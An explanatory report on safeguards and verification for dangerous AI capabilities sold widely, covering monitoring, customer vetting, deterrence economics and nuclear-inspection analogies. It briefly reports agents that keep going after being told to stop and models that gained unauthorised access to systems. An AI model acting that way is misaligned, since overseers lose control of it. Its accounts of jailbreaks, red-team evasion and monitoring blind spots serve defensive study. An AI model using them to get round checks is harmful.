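# Safeguards and verification for dangerous AI capabilities sold to many customers

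## What is sold, to whom, and the two ways to control it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train such models and sell access to them. These companies are the developers, and those who buy access are their customers. If a customer builds a product on a model, the people who use that product are its end users. Most requests from customers and end users are harmless, such as writing computer code, summarizing text or helping with a spreadsheet. But the models are now also good enough at computer security and biology to seriously help someone who intends grave harm, mainly through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Such an ability is called a dangerous capability.

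A developer whose model has a dangerous capability can withhold it from most people, or sell it widely and rely on catching those who misuse it. *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, April 2026) presented two rival developers as examples of these approaches. Anthropic was releasing Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in software, only through a small consortium named Project Glasswing, while OpenAI was opening its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to government agencies from federal to local level. The contrast was only partial, because OpenAI was also vetting the agencies.

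### From the developer to the end user

The most direct way to buy access to a model is a subscription. One person opens an account and types into a chat window, and the developer stores both sides of the conversation. Anthropic does this on its consumer plans, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The developer may not know who the person is, but it has a record of what the account asked for.

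A business more often connects its own software to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of this traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Eligible customers can instead get zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer does not store their prompts and outputs. Automated checks still run on each request as it passes, but the developer has no stored record to review later.

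That loss matters because some attacks can't be detected from any single request. Anthropic's example is a form of jailbreaking (prompting a model in a way that gets around its safeguards) in which the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one works. Anthropic therefore keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days for its most capable models, though its *Covered Models* allows eligible customers a temporary exemption. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a different system, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's stored requests and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert.

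Many large organisations buy through a cloud platform, where Amazon, Google or Microsoft runs the developer's model on its own machines. The developer may then see nothing of how customers use the model. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for other companies' models, AWS (Amazon's cloud division) copies each model into accounts that the developer cannot enter. Microsoft likewise keeps prompts to the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud away from OpenAI, and its own employees do any human review for abuse. Anthropic briefly made an exception in June 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers had to let Anthropic hold their prompts and outputs if they wanted to use Claude Fable 5, the generally available counterpart to Mythos 5. Customers objected, and the rule has since changed. Under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock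 abuse detection*, Amazon stores the Fable traffic for up to 30 days and does not pass it to Anthropic, and Amazon's own staff may review what the automated systems flag.

So on these platforms the model's developer no longer monitors its use. Developers are less willing to accept this when the capability is more dangerous. For example, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* loosens cyber safeguards for vetted security professionals, but a customer who wants this on Google's agent platform must turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

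A reseller or gateway buys access, often to several developers' models, and passes it on to others, so the developer sees one account carrying requests from many users it doesn't know. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a partial remedy, in which the gateway attaches a code to each request. The code lets the developer tell which requests come from the same end user without learning who that person is.

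The same trouble arises when a customer puts the model inside its own product, since the end users do not deal with the developer. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that customers send a scrambled username with each request. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can suspend the one user concerned when the customer sends identifiers, but otherwise may suspend the whole organisation. Customers are responsible for keeping a blocked user from coming back under a new name.

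### Why the developer cannot just remove the capability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break in, and an exploit is working code that uses the flaw. A defender looking for vulnerabilities in her own systems does much the same work as an attacker looking for them from outside. Anthropic sorts cyber requests for Fable 5 into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign work such as installing patches. Exploit development, which security professionals do every day, falls under high-risk dual use. According to Anthropic, legitimate exploit development differs from the harmful kind in who does the work and under what authorisation. Neither is a property of the code, so the same exploit can be part of a paid service or a crime.

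Biology is similar. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out that training data on pathogens helps a model assist with vaccine development, but the same knowledge could help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. Developers could filter this material out of the training data, but removing all of it would make the model much less useful for medicine and science. Filtering would also be unreliable, because a model can assemble a dangerous procedure from harmless parts, and a user can paste the missing knowledge into the prompt. Researchers have also tried to make trained models "unlearn" specific knowledge, but a modest amount of further training may restore it. The Forum's members rely more on controls they apply after release.

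How dangerous a capability is also depends on what else is available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today gives an attacker nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw. Similarly, restricting a capability that an open-weight model already offers protects very little, because anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run them beyond the developer's monitoring. Developers adjust their restrictions accordingly. Anthropic tried to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the successor could look for vulnerabilities but still not write exploits for them.

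### Controls before, during and after use

| When it acts | Control | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Before access | Containment | Keeping a capability out of most hands by withholding it, limiting it to a few customers or securing the model's weights |
| Before access | Restricted release | The form of containment in which only selected or vetted customers get the capability |
| Before access | Customer vetting | Checking who a customer is and what the access is for; banks call it "know your customer" |
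| During use | Blocking | Stopping a harmful request as it arrives, through the model's refusal or a classifier (a separate AI system that screens inputs and outputs) |
| During use | Sandboxing | Isolating a running model from outside systems |
| During or after use | Monitoring | Examining use for signs of misuse |
| After use | Detection and deterrence | Finding misuse soon enough to act on it, and discouraging it by the risk of discovery and punishment |
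| At intervals | Audit | A structured examination of a developer's or customer's practices against a standard, by someone independent of them |

Deterrence doesn't fit neatly into this order, because punishment comes after use but is meant to influence a decision made before it. Detection is timely only if it comes before the misuser can complete the harm. An exploit can run minutes after the model writes it, so reviewing the logs a week later may help the police but be too late to help the victim. A biological weapon takes laboratory work, which should leave more time for detection.

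A false positive is legitimate use that a developer wrongly flags or blocks as misuse. Developers choose how many false positives to tolerate. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set a wide "safety margin", blocking many harmless requests that looked a little like harmful ones.

People use "containment" to mean either restricted release, which limits who can use the model, or sandboxing, which limits what the running model can reach, whoever is using it. Even a perfect sandbox can't stop a customer from copying an exploit out of the chat window and running it himself. Restricting release to the right customers prevents that misuse, but the model could still go outside the system it was supposed to test. The Frontier Model Forum classes both methods as "access control", which is reasonable for an engineer's inventory but hides this difference. From here on, this report uses "containment" only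 for limits on customers' access.

Verification, which means checking by evidence that a claim is true, also happens at two levels. A developer verifies a customer's claim to be, for example, a security firm. Outsiders such as auditors or regulators verify the developer's claims that it vets the customers it says it vets and that somebody reads the alerts. A developer could be very good at verifying its customers' claims while nobody verifies its own. Some of what is called verification is weaker than checking evidence. For example, Anthropic asks organisations in its cyber programme to attest, in a signed promise, that they have certain security controls.

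### Three sources of harm

The obvious danger is a customer who buys access to do harm. Vetting may turn them away. If they get past it, or use a product that doesn't require it, the remaining safeguards are blocking and monitoring.

Harm can also come through an honest customer, if someone steals its account or an employee misuses it. Vetting the customer doesn't prevent this, because an honest customer rightly passes. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the attempted misuse in recent months involved stolen or misappropriated credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Besides monitoring, the developer can require customers to use phishing-resistant logins, access keys that expire within days, and background checks on staff.

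The model itself may also act beyond its instructions, even when nobody intends any harm. This risk is greatest with agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools. OpenAI gives the example of a system that continues after someone has told it to stop, and in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Sandboxing and close supervision address this danger much more directly than any check on the customer.

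Who should receive an alert also depends on the source of harm. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which the company planned to roll out from autumn 2026, automated systems send flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate. This suits a bank whose access keys have been stolen or whose AI agent has done something the bank didn't intend, but if the customer is the attacker, the flags go to the people who should be under investigation.

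### A penetration tester asks for an exploit

Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. Suppose a tester's client runs a website built with React, a common web toolkit, and the tester wants to know whether the site still has a vulnerability published in December 2025. She asks a model for a working exploit.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses nearly this request to show what different customers get. On an ordinary account, either the system flags the chat or the model declines and offers something safer, such as a scanner that checks version numbers. For the tester, this is a false positive. With vetted access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but declines to run the exploit against a live address. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a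 smaller group under stronger verification, builds the live attack. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT‑5.5, so the tester largely gains permission by moving up.

OpenAI now divides its vetted access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Authorised security assessments fall under Red, which individuals cannot apply for. Anthropic has a similar rule, so the tester's firm must apply for her. The firm can offer a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability or a recognised testing accreditation. A small firm with neither can show a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted report or client reference. Since she works for clients, the firm also needs a second approval. Both companies limit how far access to the capabilities that worry them most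 can pass beyond the approved customer. Under the usual arrangement, the firm's client receives finished work and never prompts the model, and OpenAI bans resale and customer-facing use of Daybreak altogether.

Approval reduces the blocking but does not end it. For instance, Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks and extortion at every tier. If the tester gives the job to an agent, OpenAI advises her firm to check each proposed action against the agreed scope, set independent limits on the agent's network access, and stop the agent whenever nobody can check its actions.

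The developer has vetted the tester, but it can't tell whether the live address belongs to her client, because the contract that makes this test lawful is in her firm's files. It therefore has to rely on monitoring. A burst of exploits against unrelated companies might mean that a key was stolen or that a tester is misusing her access, but someone can notice the pattern only if records exist and a person or system looks across them. The developer can then cut the firm off. That threat should deter a firm that depends on its access and reputation, but it should deter a thief much less, since he would lose only a stolen key. An auditor would later check whether the developer actually demanded the proofs it claims to require, and how long alerts waited before anyone acted on them.

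### The question

Almost nobody now relies solely on restriction or solely on wide sale with detection. Anthropic's list of its most capable models, which runs to November 2026, pairs each generally available Fable model with a Mythos model that only approved partners can use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. OpenAI sells its main models widely and reserves the permissive versions for customers it has vetted. The argument is about when wide sale with detection works better than restriction, and for which capabilities. Any answer has to count the defenders who go without help as well as the attackers who get it.

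## Theory: when the risk of being caught is enough

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) treated crime the way economists treat any other choice. A person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from spending his time and money on something else. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. So a government that wants less crime can raise either the chance of catching offenders or the penalty for those it catches.

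Suppose someone who misuses an AI model gains B if he is not caught. If he is caught, he loses that gain and suffers a penalty S. If the probability of being caught is p, his expected gain is (1 − p)B − pS. If he is risk-neutral, misuse is worthwhile to him whenever p is below B/(B + S). When B is 100 and S is 20, a penalty little worse than the nuisance of losing an account, the developer has to catch more than 83% of misusers to deter misuse. If S is 900, which might represent a prison term, catching more than 10% is enough.

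Becker's own formula requires a higher probability of detection, because his offender keeps the gain even after a conviction. Misuse is then worthwhile whenever p is below B/S. At S = 900 the threshold only rises from 10% to 11%. At S = 20 no probability of detection is high enough, because even a misuser who is certain to be caught comes out 80 ahead. In practice, which formula fits better depends on how early the developer detects the misuse. Cutting off a fraudster halfway through takes away part of his gain, but identifying a thief after he has sold the stolen data takes away none of it.

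Becker defined p as the share of offences that end in a conviction, which can be far below the share that a detector flags. If a detector flags 90% of misusers, staff act on half of the flags, and the police can identify the people behind half of those accounts, only 22.5% of misusers face anything worse than losing an account. That is enough to deter if S = 900, but not if S = 300, because the threshold is then 25%.

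A developer can close accounts, keep records and report people to the police, but it can't send anyone to prison, so it has much more control over p than over S. Becker cited encouraging evidence from studies of seven felonies in American states, which usually found that the probability of conviction affected crime more than the size of the punishment did. In his theory, people who like taking risks respond this way. But detection costs money. Becker showed that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those very heavily. A developer can't do that, so it has to pay for detection and hope that a government will punish offenders.

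### Why inspectors check at random

Becker assumed that the authorities choose the probability of detection. But inspectors and the people they inspect also react to each other, which game theorists call an inspection game. Avenhaus illustrated this in *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004) with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and the checks would bring in no fines. The operator would then want to stop checking, passengers would stop paying, and checks would become worthwhile again. A predictable schedule wouldn't help either, because passengers would pay only when they expected a check.

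In the stable outcome, both sides act at random. A passenger is indifferent between cheating and paying when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. The operator is indifferent between checking and not checking when the share of passengers who cheat equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. If the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and a check costs €1.50, inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2.5% travel without a ticket. Cheating never reaches zero because checking would then be a waste of money. The share of passengers who cheat depends on the cost of a check and the size of the fine, not on the fare.

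For an AI developer, this is a reason to use cheap automated checks, which should leave less misuse in equilibrium than expensive human ones. Staff time is still scarce, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) stresses that inspectors have to use limited resources strategically. If software screens every request, the developer should randomise which conversations staff read. Checks are also less effective when people can recognise them. In Munich, the city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half the cost of the ticket inspectors, although in theory the two should balance. One reason Avenhaus gives is that regular fare-dodgers could spot the inspectors before they started work. Someone planning misuse who knows which contracts leave no stored records has a similar advantage.

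Cheating persists in this game because the operator can't bind itself to keep checking. Avenhaus also models the verification of arms-control treaties, leaving out the cost of inspection. In that model, a state complies if the probability of detection is above B/(B + S), the same threshold as before. False alarms change this result. They hurt both sides, so the inspector has a reason not to inspect a state that complies, which gives the state a reason to cheat. In a version that Avenhaus developed with M. J. Canty, the inspector solves this problem by credibly announcing its inspection policy and sticking to it, and the state complies. A developer could likewise publish how closely it monitors its customers, but this will deter few people if they suspect that the developer cuts the budget for reading alerts once misuse becomes rare.

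Customers should know that the developer reviews their use, but not when. In another of Avenhaus's models, a violator gains more for every day he goes undetected, and a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to find him. The inspector can add one inspection during the year. If that inspection never misses a violation and never raises a false alarm, Avenhaus's formulas imply that the penalty needed to deter him must exceed half of what a full year of violation is worth if he can see the extra inspection take place, but only about 37% if he can't.

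### People whom punishment does not reach

Someone can escape punishment because nobody finds him or because he has nothing to lose. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that earlier writers used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" as synonyms. They propose using the first for a person nobody catches and the second for a person who can't pay. An attacker with a stolen access key and a false name is a disappearing defendant, however rich he is.

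Being unable to pay for harm changes how people behave before any harm occurs. Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. He therefore takes too few precautions, and if he is poor enough he may take none. A low chance of detection makes this worse. If a developer catches one misuser in twenty, the penalty has to exceed 19 times the gain to deter misuse. A thief who expects to make $50,000 would need to face a loss of more than $950,000, and few thieves own that much.

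Shavell was writing about accidents, so his analysis fits a careless customer better than a malicious one. If a start-up could cause far more damage than it is worth, for example by leaving its access keys exposed, the law could require it to buy insurance. This works if the insurer can observe how careful the start-up is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, a fully insured company has no financial reason to be careful. The law could also require a minimum level of assets, but this would exclude some small companies that could have paid for the average damage they cause. Shavell also considers making a related party liable, which helps if that party has money and some control over whoever causes the harm. A developer meets both conditions for its customers, at least to a degree. The remaining options, safety rules and criminal penalties, can work even on someone with no assets.

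The developer can be judgment-proof too. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may go ahead only because it can't lose more than it owns. Even a very large developer is in the same position when it decides whether to sell a model that could help someone start an epidemic, so its own financial calculation will lean towards selling.

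Deterrence suits fraud better than any other misuse. A fraudster wants money, and he can't enjoy it in prison. He may be unable to repay his victims, so a lawsuit adds little to the threat, and losing an account matters little if he can open another. But if the police can identify him and are willing to prosecute, S is large. Fraud also tends to involve many victims over some time, so detecting it halfway through protects the remaining victims and reduces his gains.

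State hackers have little to fear from foreign prosecutors while they stay at home, and their employer can pay for new accounts and front companies. The penalty S is therefore small, while the benefit B is large. With B = 1,000 and S = 20, the developer would have to catch 98% of operations to make them unprofitable. Detection can still help against spying that goes on for months, because it can cut the operation short and let the developer warn the victims, but it doesn't help against an exploit that does its damage within minutes.

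Someone planning a biological attack may expect to die, or may not care what happens to him afterwards. No penalty will deter such a person, and no court could make him pay for the damage from an epidemic. But he needs time in a laboratory, so detection can still stop him. The developer's time to act depends on when the suspicious requests come. If he gets the few answers he needs on the first day and never returns, the following months help only if someone flagged him at the start. Nuclear inspectors face a similar time limit. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, noted that they aimed to detect diverted weapons material within a month, although a prepared state could turn the metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days.

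Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classifies enforcement methods partly by the stage at which they act, and argues that different harms call for different methods. If someone can't be punished after the event, controls have to act before the harm occurs, which leaves blocking, early detection and containment.

### Finding 20 accounts in a million

Early detection is difficult because almost all customers are honest, so even an accurate detector can flag mostly honest accounts. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 20 are malicious, and its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 18 malicious accounts and about 1,000 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts would be malicious.

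Catching every malicious account would add only two to the list of flagged accounts. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.01% would remove 900 honest accounts from the list, and about 15% of the flagged accounts would then be malicious. So for a developer with limited staff, reducing false positives may help more than raising the detection rate.

If the developer suspends everyone on the original list, it cuts off 1,000 honest customers to stop 18 misusers. Reviewing each account for half an hour would take one person about 500 hours, or around three months of work, and a misuser near the end of the list may finish before the reviewer reaches them. A second automated check that confirms 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly confirms 2% of the others would leave about 16 malicious and 20 honest accounts, which a small team could investigate in a day or two. But this assumes that the two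 checks make unrelated mistakes. If one classifier flags a penetration tester because she writes exploits, the next will probably flag her for the same reason.

In theory, false positives also weaken deterrence, because customers who risk punishment even when honest have less to gain from staying honest. At these rates the effect is tiny. If B = 100, S = 900 and the customer loses 20 from a wrongful suspension, the detection rate needed for deterrence under Avenhaus's condition rises from 10% to 10.002%. False positives matter mainly because they take up reviewers' time and interrupt honest customers' work during a suspension.

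Checking every customer is much more feasible in a restricted release. A developer with 200 customers can have staff look at each of them regularly, and it knows from the vetting what each one is supposed to be doing. This is a reason to monitor vetted customers more closely than others instead of treating vetting as a substitute for monitoring.

### How quickly a short list leaks

Containment can fail if a single customer loses its access keys or employs a thief. If each of n customers has an independent chance q of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q at 1%, that chance is about 10% for 10 customers, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200. Lowering q to 0.1% reduces the figure for 200 customers to 18%, so the customers' security matters as much as their number.

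The independence assumption is doubtful. Customers share cloud platforms, login services and security products, so one breach can expose several of them at once. For a given q, these shared weaknesses make leaks rarer but larger. Suppose all 200 customers depend on one login provider with a 1% yearly chance of a breach, and nothing else can go wrong. The yearly chance of a leak is then 1% instead of 87%, but a breach would make all 200 customers leak together.

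Other factors raise the risk. A developer will probably admit the customers with the best security first, so the average q rises as the list grows. Attackers look for the weakest customer, and a method that works on one company may work on the next. The risk also accumulates over time. If each of 50 customers has a 1% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak within three years is 78%.

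The harm from a leak depends on what gets out. The developer can cancel a stolen key once it notices the theft, but it can't recall an exploit that somebody has copied. Containment also doesn't have to be permanent, because if an open-weight model will offer the same capability in a year, a restriction that holds until then provides nearly all the benefit it could.

### When does restriction cost less than sale?

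Let A be the number of attackers per year who would use the model if the developer sold it widely, not counting those whom the threat of punishment puts off. Blocking and monitoring stop a share s of them in time. Each of the others causes an expected harm H beyond what he could have done without the model. F is the cost of the safeguards, including the trouble they cause honest customers. The yearly cost of wide sale is then

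A(1 − s)H + F

Under a restricted release, L is the chance of a leak and A′ is the number of attackers who would get access through one. V is the value that excluded customers lose, including the defenders who could have used the model to protect themselves. If the developer monitors the approved customers equally well, the yearly cost is

L × A′(1 − s)H + V

For simplicity, this calculation counts the cost of the safeguards only under wide sale. Suppose A = 20, A′ = 10, s = 60%, H = $20 million, F = $10 million and V = $200 million, and there are 50 approved customers, each with a 1% chance of a leak. The figures are invented, but changing them shows which ones determine the answer.

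| Assumptions | Wide sale ($ million) | Restricted release ($ million) | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 170 | 232 | Wide sale |
| Each attack does more harm: H = $100 million | 810 | 358 | Restricted release |
| Attacks finish sooner: s = 10% | 370 | 271 | Restricted release |
| Excluded customers lose less: V = $50 million | 170 | 82 | Restricted release |
| H = $100 million, but fear of punishment puts off three-quarters of attackers | 210 | 240 | Wide sale |
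| H = $100 million, but a leak gives all 20 attackers access that nobody monitors | 810 | 990 | Wide sale |

The harm per attack and the share of attackers stopped in time affect the result most, because each multiplies the number of attackers. The number of approved customers matters less than the leak formula might suggest. With H at $100 million, going from 50 customers to 200 raises the cost of restriction from $358 million to $546 million, still well below the $810 million for wide sale. Leaks make restriction cost more than wide sale only when they give access to nearly as many attackers as wide sale would and monitoring of those attackers is weaker.

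V is easy to overlook because nobody sees the attacks that a defender would have prevented. V is also linked to H. If customers can get similar help from another model, they lose little by being excluded, but attackers can get that help too, so the restriction prevents little harm.

For biological weapons, the result depends on how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success, which nobody can measure well. If there is one would-be attacker a year, the model raises his chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and a successful attack costs $1 trillion, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the other starting figures stay the same and a leak would give him access half of the time, restricted release is better unless the developer can stop at least 76% of such attackers in time. If the model raises his chance by one percentage point instead, the developer has to stop nearly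 98%. A society might also reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of an epidemic, which would strengthen the case for restriction.

### A model of the harm that safeguards leave

The hardest quantity to estimate is the harm that remains when a capability is sold widely with safeguards in place. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to calculate it from tests. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example involves an imaginary developer that sells an AI assistant, and it considers attackers who are novices, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

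The developer first hires a red team to try to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long each request takes. When the developer would normally ban a red-team member's account, it tells them so and adds a time penalty instead, because constant bans would interrupt the search for weaknesses. A separate team works out how long the penalty should be by trying to get round the identity checks and open new accounts.

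The results go into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a) and the damage from a successful one (D). They also estimate how long novices are willing to keep trying, and how the chance of success grows with the time they spend. The yearly risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) is the distribution of how long novices spend. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for one with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds.

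Safeguards reduce this harm by making it take longer to cause. Suppose a novice using an assistant without safeguards needs 60 answers to reach a 10% chance of success and can use two a day, so he needs 30 days. If each answer also takes a day of evading safeguards, he needs 90 days. If half of all novices would keep going for 30 days but only one in twenty would for 90, the safeguards stop nine in ten of those who would otherwise have reached that 10% chance, without catching anyone.

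Delay of this kind works even on people who don't fear prison, an effect that Becker's condition omits. But Clymer and colleagues don't model deterrence, because they fix the number of attempts per year and assume that an account ban only delays the attacker. Their estimate is therefore too high if the prospect of a police report deters some people. It could also be too low, since a capable assistant might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried.

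Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden failure of the safeguards, in which someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the assistant to answer any harmful request. Because attempts at misuse take a long time, the risk rises gradually, and in their example it takes three months to exceed the developer's limit. The developer keeps testing its safeguards after release and promises to correct any problem within one month, restricting access if necessary, so the risk stays below the limit. They chose the one month arbitrarily, and the three months depend on the simulation's inputs. The promise also requires a developer willing to withdraw a product its customers rely on.

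Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and admit that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. That is hard for the assumption that no novice succeeds in less than two weeks. The assumption is plausible for someone trying to make a pathogen, but a working exploit can do harm the same day. They accept that a developer probably couldn't react quickly enough to fast attacks, and leave these to future work. They also expect the argument to be hard to make if a handful of requests is enough to cause serious harm.

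Clymer and colleagues also assume that the assistant changes only how long an attack takes. It could also make a successful attack more destructive or encourage a novice to persist, in which case D and f(t) would be wrong. They further assume that novices make the same requests, in the same order, with or without safeguards. The red team may rephrase requests, split them up and use other AI models, which covers much of what a real attacker would try, but not switching to a different route to harm, for which the experts wrote no test requests. The risk model also treats attempts as independent, which they aren't if many people use the same jailbreak. A shared jailbreak needn't change the average harm per year, but it makes the worst years much worse.

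The restriction to novices matters more than any of these. The safety case needs a separate argument that the assistant adds no serious risk from anyone else, such as a trained biologist or a state. These attackers have more money and patience, so 60 extra days would deter them much less.

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with very uncertain inputs, and the British AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarises the same research, presents the method as one of several approaches. Even with perfect inputs, the method would answer only part of the question, because it compares the risk with a fixed limit and leaves V out of the calculation. A developer could find that its safeguarded model exceeds the limit without learning whether keeping the model from defenders would do more harm than releasing it.

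## The record of nuclear inspection, bank checks and spyware sales

Most of the numbers in such calculations are still guesses for AI, but other fields have tried similar controls for decades. Nuclear inspectors check that states allowed to use nuclear material don't make bombs from it. Banks look for criminals among millions of honest customers. A few companies vet governments before selling them phone-hacking tools.

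### Counting plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Cochran quotes the aim of its standard agreement with these states, INFCIRC/153, as timely detection if a state diverts significant quantities of nuclear material, and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". A state may run reactors and even enrich uranium, but the inspectors have to notice in time if it starts building a bomb.

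A significant quantity is roughly what a state needs for one bomb, allowing for losses. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Cochran and his colleagues wanted to cut these figures by a factor of about eight, because a skilled state can build a bomb with less. The IAEA bases its goals for detecting a diversion on the conversion time, which is how long a state needs to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Cochran thinks even a goal matching the shortest conversion time would leave too little time for diplomacy. The IAEA's staff would have to report to its board, and the board to the UN Security Council, before anyone put pressure on the state.

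The inspectors' basic method is material accounting, which resembles a shop's stocktaking. They take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what is there. Seals show whether someone has opened a container between visits, and cameras record what moves. This works because plutonium can't be copied, so if some is missing, someone has moved it or measured it wrongly.

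Measurement errors can be as large as the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. In one of Cochran's examples, a small plant reprocesses 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 800 kg of plutonium. The books at such plants typically fail to balance by 0.5–1%, which here is 4–8 kg. The operator could take one significant quantity over a year without inspectors being able to detect it. At a plant ten times larger, this would take about a month. Inspectors also can't investigate every small discrepancy. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, gives the IAEA's false-alarm rate as 5%, so 100 tests of honest operators would produce about five alarms.

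Iraq evaded material accounting by not declaring its uranium enrichment programme. It had signed a safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel at its Tuwaitha research centre. They counted correctly, but they checked only what Iraq declared. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered that Iraq had been working on enrichment for years, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

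The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts the Protocol declares much more, including its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. Cochran quotes the nuclear proliferation specialist Marvin Miller, who judged that such sampling had dramatically improved the chance of catching a declared plant that secretly makes weapons-grade uranium. But states can refuse the Protocol. Iran applied it provisionally for two periods and stopped in 2021.

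It is hard to tell how well nuclear safeguards work, because a state that gave up on a bomb for fear of inspectors leaves no sign of having done so. Roberts's *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* finds little evidence that the agency has prevented a diversion in time. The IAEA itself has written that deterrence matters in very few real cases, if any, and puts more weight on reassuring states about each other. The agency has sometimes detected cheating without being able to stop it. In 1992 its samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency took the case to the Security Council, but North Korea eventually left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

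### Is there anything to count in AI?

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. She rated how feasible these equivalents would be, not how many cheats they would catch.

Of the three tools she discusses in detail, a database of public information got the highest rating. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and company announcements twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each entry. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting got a medium rating. Developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and could add known cases of misuse. An inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on lists of nuclear material, got a low rating because no international body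 has the power to demand one.

The ratings mostly reflect how much consent each tool requires. For catching a customer who misuses a model, the most feasible tool is probably also the weakest, since public information doesn't show what the customer asked the model to do. Krawec's suggestion to copy how the IAEA combines its sources is more useful. The agency compares what a state declares with what inspectors measure and what it learns elsewhere, so a false declaration has to be consistent with both to go undetected.

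In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object to the whole analogy between nuclear and AI governance. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel that works only because bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium, which few countries can supply. AI has no equivalent ingredient. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them to China, better algorithms can reduce how many a developer needs, and trained models are software that people can copy.

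In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear supplies. TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single company, ASML. Inspectors could therefore keep track of the ten largest data centres, but he expects it to be much harder to track the largest thousand or to find out whether a company has switched off an important safety feature. He adds that some dangerous changes could conceivably take hours or even seconds, whereas the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb.

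This disagreement is mainly about who can train a powerful model. Counting chips is a poor way to detect misuse by customers, because a request for an exploit can take no more computing than a request for a recipe.

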